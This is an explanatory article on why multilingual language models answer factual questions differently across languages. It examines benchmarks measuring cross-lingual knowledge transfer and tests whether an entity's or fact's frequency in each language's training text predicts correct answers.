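# Why multilingual language models answer the same question differently across languages, and the role of entity frequency

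## What is a language-dependent error?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The wrong answer is a language-dependent error. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA2, an open model from Meta. Given the Chinese prompt 加拿大的首都在哪里?答案是: ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:"), LLaMA2 continued with 多伦多 (Toronto). The correct answer was 渥太华 (Ottawa), and the model answers "Ottawa" when asked in English.

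Toronto is a plausible mistake. It is Canada's largest city, and LLaMA2 wrote its name in correct Chinese, so the model had evidently recognized that the question called for a Canadian city. It had also learned the fact, since it answers correctly in English. Bilingual people rarely fail in this way. Citing psychological research, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* that bilingual people recall things somewhat better in the language in which they learned them, but can usually recall them in the other.

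### How a model learns from text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, seven billion of them in the version of LLaMA2 that Wang and colleagues used. During training, a program runs through an enormous amount of text and has the model predict, at every point, what comes next. It then shifts the numbers a little, so that whatever really came next would have been more probable. For a text made up of the pieces w₁, w₂, …, w_N, the model's probability is the product of all the single predictions:

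p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Training increases this product for the training texts, without marking any sentence as a fact. "Ottawa" becomes a probable continuation of "The capital of Canada is" because people writing in English have often continued the sentence that way. The equivalent Chinese sentence consists of different pieces, so English text helps with it only to the extent that the model has learned to represent the two sentences similarly.

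The pieces are called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, and a rarer one is split into several. In multilingual BERT, an early model that Google trained on 104 Wikipedias, "Hamburg" is one token, but the French "Hambourg" is two, "Ham" and "bourg" (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021, *Multilingual LAMA*). The same city can therefore be harder to name in one language than in another. Longer names also give the model more chances to make a mistake partway through. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" share the first token "Ant", so a model can start to write "Antwerp" and produce "Antananarivo" instead.

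The text a model learns from, before its developers tune it to follow instructions, is its training corpus, and each language's share is that language's corpus. The shares are very unequal. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, collected about 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages and published the counts. English has 16 trillion tokens, or 55%. All the other languages together have 13 trillion, and these are themselves unevenly spread:

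| Language | Tokens in the collection of Oepen and colleagues | English tokens for each token in this language (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 658 billion | 24 |
| French | 584 billion | 27 |
| Czech | 126 billion | 130 |
| Ukrainian | 81 billion | 200 |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 5,000 |

Developers mix such material in different proportions. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's corpus and 31.3% of the corpus of BLOOM, another open multilingual model, according to Wang and colleagues. For MrBERT, a recent model covering some 35 European languages, English made up 67% of the tokens and Irish 0.01%, based on the counts in *MrBERT* (2026). Developers also filter the material, so the amount of text on the web in a language is a poor guide to what a given model was trained on. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of that open model kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in twenty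 large languages.

A small corpus can also differ from a large one in subject matter. In up to 25 of the language collections that Oepen and colleagues assembled, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. Such text presumably mentions Jerusalem far more often than Ottawa. Automatic language labels are also sometimes wrong. Most of the "Bosnian" documents that the team's readers inspected were in another language, chiefly Serbian, so a count of names in the Bosnian corpus would include names from text in other languages.

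### Entities, facts and two kinds of question

An entity is a person, place, organisation, species or kind of object that a question is about. Researchers write a fact about an entity as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Entity frequency is the number of mentions of an entity in one language's training corpus, so Canada has one frequency in English and another in Chinese.

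Fact frequency is the number of documents in which a triple's subject and object both appear. Liu and colleagues use it to estimate how often people state the fact. The estimate is rough because a travel report that names Canada and Ottawa adds to the count even if it doesn't mention that Ottawa is the capital. A search for "France" and "Paris" also can't separate English documents from French ones, because both words are spelled the same in the two languages.

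Cross-lingual transfer means answering in one language with knowledge learned from text in another. If transfer were complete, the amount of Chinese text about Canada in a model's training data would hardly matter, as long as the model could write the names in Chinese. The amount of text in one language can therefore explain language-dependent errors only if transfer is incomplete.

Most of the research concerns factual questions, which have an answer one can look up. Commonsense questions ask what things are like, what they are used for, or what people do with them. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) included both kinds in an English fill-in-the-gap test. One commonsense item was "Ravens can ___", with "fly" as the answer. Another was "A pond is for ___", with "fish" as the answer. BERT-large, an English model from Google, was marked wrong on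 the second because it ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" higher, though few people would object to any of the three. A pond is an entity in the sense used here, but the question about it has several good answers, which writers seldom state.

### The early tests

Petroni and colleagues called their test LAMA, and much of the later work used its method. They turned each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and credited a model with the fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT-large did so for 32.3% of the facts in the largest factual set and 19.2% of the commonsense items. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, extended the idea to 23 languages and to answers of more than one token. The multilingual models of the day scored under 15% even in English and Spanish, and under 5% in some languages with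 little text, among them Marathi and Yoruba. The low scores were partly due to the format, since telling multilingual BERT how many tokens the answer had raised its accuracy by 75% on average, in relative terms. Correct answers also overlapped little between languages, which is the finding most relevant to language-dependent errors. Of the facts that multilingual BERT got right in at least one language, half were right in one language only, and even English and Dutch, the closest pair, shared just 34% of their correct answers. Kassner and colleagues then translated LAMA into 53 languages and had the model choose among answers of the right type, for instance only cities for a birthplace. Multilingual BERT did reasonably well in 21 languages and reached less than 60% of its English score in the other 32. Its answers also favoured countries where the language of the question is spoken. For one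 set of items about where something was created, the most common answer was Italy in Italian, Germany in German and Japan in English, although the underlying facts were the same. When Kassner and colleagues took the answer that the model gave in the most languages, the score rose from 35.0% for English alone to 41.1%, so the model knew some facts in other languages that it got wrong in English.

These models had a few hundred million parameters and could not hold a conversation, so their absolute scores are of historical interest. But the uneven overlap between languages persists in later models, as LLaMA2's answer about Canada shows.

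### The frequency explanation and its rivals

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the facts multilingual BERT got right in only one language tended to be ones that people mostly write about in that language. Given the English sentence "Tencent QQ is developed by ___", the model filled the gap with "QQ", but in Chinese it gave the right answer, Tencent. Tencent is a Chinese company, and the researchers thought its name probably occurs more often in the Chinese training text.

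According to the frequency explanation, language-dependent errors occur when the entity is rare in the training corpus of the question's language. If this is right, wrong answers within a language should mostly involve rarely mentioned entities, and the same entity should cause errors in languages where it is rare but few in languages where it is common. Adding training text about the entity in a language where it is rare should also correct the errors there. If models failed just as often on entities that are common in a language's corpus, that would count against the explanation.

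Rarity alone cannot fully explain language-dependent errors. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on English text answered some questions correctly in other languages even though the facts were rare in those languages. They argue that this was mostly due to transfer from English. Rarity may make an error more likely without making it certain.

The relevant frequency could be that of the question's subject or that of its answer. The Ottawa question is about Canada, which is surely not rare in Chinese text. If anything is rare, it is Ottawa, either overall or compared with Toronto. Chinese writers may mention Ottawa often but Toronto more often, and a model relying on loose association would then choose Toronto. Petroni and colleagues found some early support for looking at the answer. BERT-large's accuracy rose with the number of times the object of a fact (the answer) appeared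 in its training text, but not with the subject's frequency. This is a correlation in one English model, so it only suggests that the answer's frequency is worth counting.

Several other explanations would produce the same wrong answer:

- The model has stored the fact but does not retrieve it for this question. A different wording, or a hint, might bring out Ottawa in Chinese. This is a retrieval failure, as opposed to a knowledge gap, where the model cannot produce the fact in any language tested.
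- The model misunderstands the question. Among the errors that Jiang and colleagues examined were answers of the wrong type altogether, such as a date where the sentence called for a place.
- The answer gets lost on output: the model arrives at the right answer internally and goes wrong in putting it into the language of the question. Wang and colleagues trace the Toronto answer to this last step.
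- The item is badly translated. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, had native speakers of 11 languages check machine-translated question templates. On average the reviewers judged 16% of them wrong and amended another 20%.
- The true answer differs by region, as with the side of the road people drive on, and the test accepts only one.
- The answer varies by chance, or with details that should not matter. When Fierro and Søgaard removed the punctuation at the end of their Chinese sentences, multilingual BERT's accuracy went from 22% to 27%. Rewording did more damage. Averaged over languages, two phrasings of the same question drew the same answer only 43% of the time.

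Some of these can be true together with the frequency explanation. A model that has seldom seen 渥太华 may have learned the fact from English text but still fail to write the name in Chinese. Rarity would then be the cause of an error that occurs at output. A bad translation, however, can make a model look ignorant of an entity that its training text covers well. Finding that errors mostly involve rare entities would not show how rarity causes the errors. It would also be weak evidence for the frequency explanation if translators most often got the names of rare entities wrong.

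## How are differences between languages measured?

The simplest measure is accuracy per language, the share of questions a model answers correctly in that language. Researchers often report the gap in accuracy between two languages. Neither figure shows which questions the model got right, so neither can be used to count language-dependent errors.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions in English and in Bengali. Each gets 70 right in English and 45 in Bengali. Model A gets the same 40 questions right in both languages, while Model B gets only 30 right in both.

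| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40 | 30 |
| Right in English only | 30 | 40 |
| Right in Bengali only | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong in both languages | 25 | 15 |
| Accuracy gap | 25 points | 25 points |

The accuracy gap equals the number of questions answered correctly only in English minus the number answered correctly only in Bengali, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Model A answers 35 questions correctly in only one language and Model B answers 55, but their gaps are the same. Model B can produce 85 of the answers in at least one language, compared with 75 for Model A, so it has more to gain from better cross-lingual transfer, which a developer couldn't tell from accuracy alone.

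### Counting shared answers

Overlap is the measure behind Jiang and colleagues' figure of 34% for English and Dutch:

overlap = right in both languages / right in at least one

Model A's overlap is 40/75, or 53%, and Model B's is 30/85, or 35%.

Two related measures treat one language as the source of the knowledge and the other as the target:

overall score = right in both languages / all questions

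transfer score = right in both languages / right in the source language

With English as the source, Model A has an overall score of 40% and a transfer score of 40/70, or 57%. Model B's scores are 30% and 30/70, or 43%. The overall score is the transfer score multiplied by accuracy in the source language, so a model can raise its overall score by learning more facts in English. The transfer score leaves out facts the model doesn't know in English, so even a model that knew only five facts in English would score 100% if it repeated all five in Bengali.

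The choice of source language matters a great deal. If Bengali is the source, Model A's transfer score is 40/45, or 89%.

Unequal accuracies also limit these figures. With only 45 right answers in Bengali, neither the overlap nor the transfer score from English can exceed 45/70, or 64%. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, a model would still answer about 31 or 32 of the questions (70% of 45) correctly in both, so Model B's 30 is no evidence of shared knowledge.

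### Comparing rankings

Overlap gives no credit for agreement on a wrong answer. A model that answers "Toronto" in both Chinese and Greek is at least consistent, and the shared mistake may come from shared knowledge. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure called RankC to separate consistency from accuracy. The model ranks the same N candidate answers in each language, and RankC compares the top of the two lists, then the top two, and so on:

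P@j = number of candidates in the top j of both lists / j

consistency = w₁·P@1 + w₂·P@2 + … + w_N·P@N

w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

The weights w_j add up to 1 and shrink quickly, so the first few places decide most of the score. RankC is the average consistency over all questions.

Qi and colleagues use the original language of *The Godfather* as an example. In English the model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian, and in Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The first choices agree, so P@1 is 1. Only one of the top two candidates is shared, so P@2 is 1/2. All three candidates are in both lists, so P@3 is 1. The weights for P@1, P@2 and P@3 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the weighted sum is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The model is highly consistent, even though its first choice is wrong in both languages.

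When RankC compares rankings of ten candidates, the first position has a weight of about 0.63. Two languages in which the model always makes the same first choice therefore score at least 63%, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level as high. If the model never makes the same first choice in both languages, the score can still reach 37%, provided the only difference is that its top two candidates are swapped each time. Unrelated rankings would average about 16%.

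The scores in 2023 were low compared with those figures. Qi and colleagues took from the earlier test sets the 6,792 questions that were available in 17 languages with all their candidate answers. BLOOM-3b had an average RankC of 25%, and two other multilingual models, XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, averaged 32%. Model size made little difference to RankC, which rose only from 23% to 25% between the BLOOM versions with 560 million and 3 billion parameters, while accuracy rose from 21% to 26%.

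The best predictor of consistency was the share of tokens that two languages have in common. In a larger set of 53 languages, this share had a correlation with RankC of 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for how closely the languages are related. When the researchers measured shared tokens on separate text, the correlation was still above 0.6. This complicates counting entity frequency by language, because if English and Spanish spell a name the same way, English mentions of it may also help the model in Spanish.

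Qi and colleagues also edited BLOOM-3b directly so that, in English, it favoured "Microsoft" over "Apple" as Steve Jobs's employer. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had RankC scores of about 50% with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which scored about 25%, the model still preferred "Apple". Five further edits, some about the same people or products, gave the same pattern. The experiment is small, but it suggests that RankC reflects something about how the model stores facts.

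RankC requires a fixed list of candidates and the model's probability for each of them. Companies often don't release these probabilities for their chatbots, and later tests mostly went back to counting correct answers.

### Asking about a country in its own language

If models learn facts mainly from the language people use to write about those facts, they should answer questions about a country best in that country's language. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested this with 13 languages, each paired with one country. They wrote about 800 questions asking which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician belongs to, and translated each into all 13 languages. When asked about the artist Rashed Al Shashai, several models correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic but got the country wrong in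 English and Swahili.

All 14 open models in the study made fewer errors in a country's own language. Llama-3-70B had an error rate of 2.4% in the country's own language and 9.9% in other languages. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 10% and 46%. Every language and every country contributes to both averages, so a general weakness in one language, such as Swahili, shouldn't produce the difference by itself.

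The result fits the frequency explanation, but a bias toward naming the country where the language is spoken could also explain it. When the question is in the country's own language, the right answer is always that country, so a model that answered "Saudi Arabia" to everything in Arabic would make no errors on the Saudi questions. Kassner and colleagues had found a bias of this kind in multilingual BERT. Counting how often the models wrongly name the home country would show how much of the advantage comes from this bias rather than from knowledge.

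Aggarwal and colleagues also define a transfer score of their own, which uses only the difference d between the two error rates:

knowledge transferability = 2 · (1 / (d + 1) − 1/2)

This measure has the same weakness as the accuracy gap. It equals 1 whenever the error rates are equal, even if the model is wrong every time. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore combine it with a score for factual accuracy.

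Error rates also combine different kinds of failure. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it misidentified the name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered "Brazil". The model had Dijon's location stored but failed to identify the name in Hindi script.

### Facts with an article in only one language

A famous fact appears in many languages' training text, and a model may learn it separately in each, so correct answers in two languages don't prove that the model transferred the fact from one to the other. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built their test, *ECLeKTic*, by using Wikipedia to look for facts that people write about in only one language. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

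The team sampled 100 articles from each of 12 languages' Wikipedias, as they stood in July 2023. Each article had at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Google's model Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human reviewers then removed questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would need, for example that a question about the TV show *Survivor* meant the Israeli version. Other reviewers corrected machine translations into the remaining languages, going through English where necessary. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 items.

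Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives its accuracy in the source language, about 64%. GPT-4o had a lower overall score (38.8%) but a slightly higher transfer score (67.0%), so it answered fewer questions correctly in the source language but transferred about the same share of those answers. Small open models did far worse. Gemma 2 9B scored 8.7% overall and 40.3% on transfer, and OLMo 2 7B scored 1.6% and 17.2%.

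The true transfer rates are probably a little lower. The 4,608 items include the 384 originals, and if the averages include them, every question a model gets right in its source language counts as one successful transfer from that language to itself. Without the originals, Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate would be about 62% instead of 65%, and OLMo's would be about 10% instead of 17%.

Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). German and Indonesian are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet. The perfect score is based on few answers, since only 16 questions come from German. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi and 59.6% into Hindi.

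Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help given | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Source language and title of the article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The relevant text in the source language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

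The last row shows that when the model is given the text, it can nearly always understand the question and answer it in another language, so weak language skill explains few of the failures. The improvement from the title is harder to interpret. The title may have helped the model recall a stored fact, but it also supplied the entity's name in its original spelling, which alone might prevent a confusion like the one over Dijon.

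Transfer scores are also hard to compare between models. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the score depends on how reliably a model answers even in the source language. If a model gets a question right half the time in every language, its transfer score is only 50%, even though language makes no difference to it, because a correct answer in German doesn't make the next attempt in Hindi more likely to succeed. They suggest asking each question ten times in each language and fitting a straight line, through zero, to the success rates in the source and target languages. The slope is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, and a slope of 1 means equal success in both.

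The choice of measure can change the conclusion. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has a higher ECLeKTic transfer score than the 20-billion one (61% against 53.5%), but both have a HAT score of about 0.82. Across 20 models, some from 2026, Bajpai and colleagues found that newer models had nearly closed the gap between languages in school mathematics and had come close on academic multiple-choice questions, but they found no such progress on ECLeKTic. The difference between languages that share a script and languages that don't also appeared only on ECLeKTic, which is the only one of the three tests that depends mainly on recalling facts about particular entities.

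### Does a missing article mean missing text?

ECLeKTic assumes that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a topic, that language's training text has little or nothing about it. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and check it with a second set of questions, built from the most viewed articles that were missing in at least one of the 12 languages. They asked each question only in the languages without the article. Popular topics should come up more often outside Wikipedia, so if such mentions were inflating the results, transfer should have been clearly higher on this set.

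In the check for leakage, Gemini 2.0 Pro rose from 65.0% to 67.8%, GPT-4o barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 60.8% to 56.8%. This is mildly reassuring, but the check only compares one set of missing articles with another, and both sets could leak to a similar degree. Nobody searched the training text.

Some leakage is likely. A fact can appear in an article about something else, as when an article on a film lists its foreign voice actors. Web text is also much larger than Wikipedia, especially in English, where fan sites and news reports cover many subjects that have no Wikipedia article. The assumption is probably safer for Hebrew or Hindi than for English. The assumption has also become weaker over time, because Wikipedias have grown since July 2023 and the ECLeKTic questions are now public in all 12 languages. Finally, some questions don't require rare knowledge. For example,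 anyone who recognizes Bremerhaven as a German city can answer the question about which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in.

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter selection rule than ECLeKTic. It starts from articles that have an English counterpart and keeps only facts that the English version omits. It also drops every question that the tested model can already answer in either language. It has a different aim, which is to study which of two supplied documents a model follows. ECLeKTic could adopt the check on individual facts, though this would still cover only one article. It couldn't drop the questions a model can already answer, because that would remove every successful transfer along with the leaks.

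Leakage makes transfer look better than it is, because training text about a fact in the target language can only make the question easier. It therefore casts more doubt on the successful transfers ECLeKTic records than on the failures. If a model knows a fact in German but gets it wrong in Hindi, a few mentions of the fact in Hindi training text wouldn't explain the error, although a faulty translation or chance variation between repeated answers might.

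### Teaching a fact in one language

Teaching a model a fact is the surest way to know which language it learned the fact from. Unlike ECLeKTic, *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) does this, using films, music and sports matches released or played at least six months after the model's training text ends. Guo, Tsai and colleagues ask the model for a summary of each one and discard any it recognizes. They then train the model further on documents about the rest in one language and test it with multiple-choice questions in the others.

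They tested six small open models in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Four of them had also taken ECLeKTic:

| Model | Transfer score on ECLeKTic | Transfer score on LiveCLKTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

Scores are much higher on LiveCLKTBench than on ECLeKTic, though they should be lower if leakage were the main difference between the tests. The format is partly responsible, because each LiveCLKTBench question has four options and a model that transferred nothing would still get about a quarter right. Correcting for that lowers Qwen's score from 74.7% to about 66%, still far above its 23.5% on ECLeKTic. Other differences also make LiveCLKTBench easier. The model has just been trained on the documents, up to five times, and it only has to recognize the answer,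 while ECLeKTic requires it to write one. Some questions can also be guessed, such as one about the theme of a pop song with "love and longing" among the options. Testing the model on the same questions before the extra training would show how much guessing raises the scores.

The pattern between languages was much the same as on ECLeKTic. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Chinese than among the three European languages, and often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Every model had its lowest transfer on sports questions, between 47% and 64%. Many of these questions are presumably about scores and other details that are hard to guess.

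*Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) uses invented facts. Its test, CLKT_X, includes 400 fictional people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a home city. No earlier text in any language can contain these facts. The researchers train a model on questions and answers about all 400 people in English and about half of them in a second language. They then test it in the second language on the other half. Training continues until the model gets 90% of a validation set right, so the result is close to a transfer score. The answers are open-ended, which removes the one-in-four chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question.

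Llama 8B had the best result, 46.75% from English to French. It reached 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. The lowest score of any model was 8%, for Qwen 8B in Japanese. These scores are lower than those on LiveCLKTBench, but invented facts may be harder to transfer between languages than real ones. Guo and colleagues object to fictional facts because they connect poorly with what a model already knows. For example, a model already knows the actors and genre of a new film, but has no related knowledge to connect an invented Polish person to his year of birth.

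CLKT_X also has a part about 400 real people, and it shows how easily these measures get confused. Lasik and colleagues report an "overlap" with English that, by their formula, is a transfer score because it divides by the number of right answers in English. Their published figures don't fit that formula. Llama 1B got 21% right in English and 7% in Japanese, so at most a third of its correct English answers could also be right in Japanese, but the reported overlap is 75%. The figures make sense if the division was by the number of right answers in Japanese. In that case, they mean that the model also knows in English most of what it knows in Japanese, which is a much weaker finding than successful transfer from English.

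The people in the fictional part are invented, so no text in any language mentioned them before the experiment, and the tested facts never appear in the second language. Models still answered up to 47% of the questions, which fits the transfer from English that Liu and colleagues reported. Differences in how often people had written about these facts can't explain the wide spread between languages.

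General exposure to a language may be part of the reason. A version of Llama 8B with extra training on Polish text scored 42% in Polish, compared with 28% for the ordinary version. The people are fictional, so the extra text can't have mentioned them. It would have mentioned their home cities, which are real, but two of the three facts about each person are years. Extra Japanese text brought a smaller gain, from 15% to 19%, and extra Chinese text brought none.

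## Does entity frequency predict which answers are right?

The fictional people in CLKT_X all started from a frequency of zero, while real entities range from no mentions to many millions. If a model's training corpus is public, researchers can count the mentions and check whether the model does better on common entities than on rare ones. The best-known early study of this kind covered only English.

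### Counting documents in English

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured fact frequency for the questions in two large English test sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that decides which entity a name in a text refers to, so "Alighieri" could count as Dante. They dropped questions with a count of zero because they believed most zeros were linking errors.

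Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant training documents. The largest version of BLOOM correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues used only English questions and the English part of BLOOM's corpus, so they did not test whether documents in one language help a model answer questions in another.

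The counts were rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. Counting documents that mentioned both entities still predicted accuracy better than counting either entity alone. The frequencies of the question's entity and the answer's entity each correlated with accuracy, but both correlations disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Models probably do better on questions about common entities mainly because more documents mention those entities together with the facts in question. Petroni and colleagues' early finding about the frequency of the answer may have had the same cause.

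Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text, and the annotators did best on the rarest facts. This rules out the explanation that the questions are confusing, but it provides little evidence about how hard the facts are to remember.

The strongest evidence in "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" is a retraining test. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on an English web corpus. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency range and deleted every document that mentioned both the main entity in one of those questions and its answer, which removed about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on what was left, did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. It did about as well on questions that had lost only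 a few, but the first model had already got most of those wrong. This suggests that frequency helps cause correct answers in English. But the second model also had 30% less training, and the researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on other questions too would have shown how much the shorter training alone lowered accuracy.

### Frequency and the way a model represents facts

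Frequent facts also seem to have a simpler form inside a model. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, a vector, and transforms it in many steps before it produces an answer. For some relations, a single simple calculation gives nearly the same result as all these steps:

answer vector ≈ W · subject vector + b

W and b are the same for every subject of the relation, so one calculation links France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested when this calculation works. They used it to edit a subject's vector, for example to make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument, and scored each relation by how often the edits succeeded.

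The score correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of its subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, edits worked more than 90% of the time for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. That threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

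A model can also answer correctly without this simple form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. But the edits worked only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered text, so they make no causal claim.

### Twelve languages and one model

Liu and colleagues extended the counting to other languages. They tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts from KLAR, a test set by Wang and colleagues. The model's training corpus, Dolma, is public and mostly English. The facts cover 12 relations, such as capital, continent, religion and place of birth. Each question exists in Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Ukrainian. The model saw three worked examples before each question, and its answer counted as correct if it contained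 the expected name. The researchers measured fact frequency in Dolma separately for each language, using that language's spelling of the names.

After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of fact frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak at 5,000 and 10,000 steps but reached 0.95 at 30,000. Liu and colleagues describe the relationship as growing more pronounced over training. Most of that growth must have come in the first tenth of training, because the correlation did not rise afterwards. Accuracy may still have come to increase more steeply with frequency, which a correlation doesn't measure.

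The trend also appeared within single languages. In Russian, for instance, the model answered almost perfectly when more than 1,000 documents contained the pair.

### What a correlation of 0.93 means

A single answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of being right has to be calculated from a group of facts. The 0.93 figure describes how closely the group averages follow a straight line, and averaging hides the variation within each group.

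Suppose a model answers four equally large groups of facts, ordered from rarest to most frequent, with accuracies of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between frequency group and accuracy is 1 across the four group averages, but only 0.45 across individual facts. Someone who predicted failure for the two rarer groups and success for the other two would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

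Individual facts do behave irregularly. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia and tested them at intervals during training. Between tests, their largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared at most ten times in that interval's training data, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

Pooling the languages probably strengthens the correlation further. OLMo-7B was trained on far more English than Arabic, so English facts have higher counts and the model is better at understanding English questions and writing English names. Some of the 0.93 correlation may therefore reflect the model's ability in each language rather than how often the facts occur. The trends within single languages avoid this problem, but the graphs behind them leave out facts that never occur in the corpus, because zero has no logarithm.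 In the languages with non-Latin scripts, most facts occur very rarely or not at all.

Fame is another possible cause, because people write about famous entities in many languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that Persian frequency still tracked accuracy in Persian after the researchers removed every mention of the subjects from the Persian training text. The model could not have learned from the mentions they counted, so English frequency, which tends to be high for the same entities, is the likelier explanation.

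### Can frequency predict single answers?

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether each answer was correct from the fact's frequency. For each language, they chose a frequency threshold and predicted a correct answer for every fact at or above it. With the best threshold, these predictions were right for 60% to 84% of the facts, depending on the language. They call this much better than random guessing.

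Random guessing is too easy a comparison, however, because OLMo-7B fails on most Arabic questions. It answered only 210 of the 1,197 correctly, so always predicting failure would be right 987 times. The threshold rule is right 988 times. Only one fact reaches its threshold of 3,485 documents, so it predicts failure for all the others. Its 209 mistakes, 17.5% of the facts, are all questions that the model answered correctly.

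Liu and colleagues give full counts for facts whose spelling is not shared with another of the 12 languages, so the same comparison is possible for every language. In English, French and Spanish, the model is right more often than wrong, so the best constant prediction is that every answer is right.

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Model's accuracy | Threshold rule is right | Best constant prediction is right |
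|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 19 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 5 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 40.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 37.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 201 | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Chinese | 502 | 26.3% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Ukrainian | 219 | 22.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Korean | 402 | 20.0% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
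| Japanese | 352 | 18.4% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Greek | 483 | 16.6% | 83.5% | 83.4% |

Over all 12 languages, knowing the frequency adds 121 correct predictions to about 12,900, or less than one percentage point. Even this slightly overstates the gain, because Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same facts they then predicted. They found that moving a threshold by up to 20% hardly changed the rule's accuracy and took this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect this result if the threshold made little difference.

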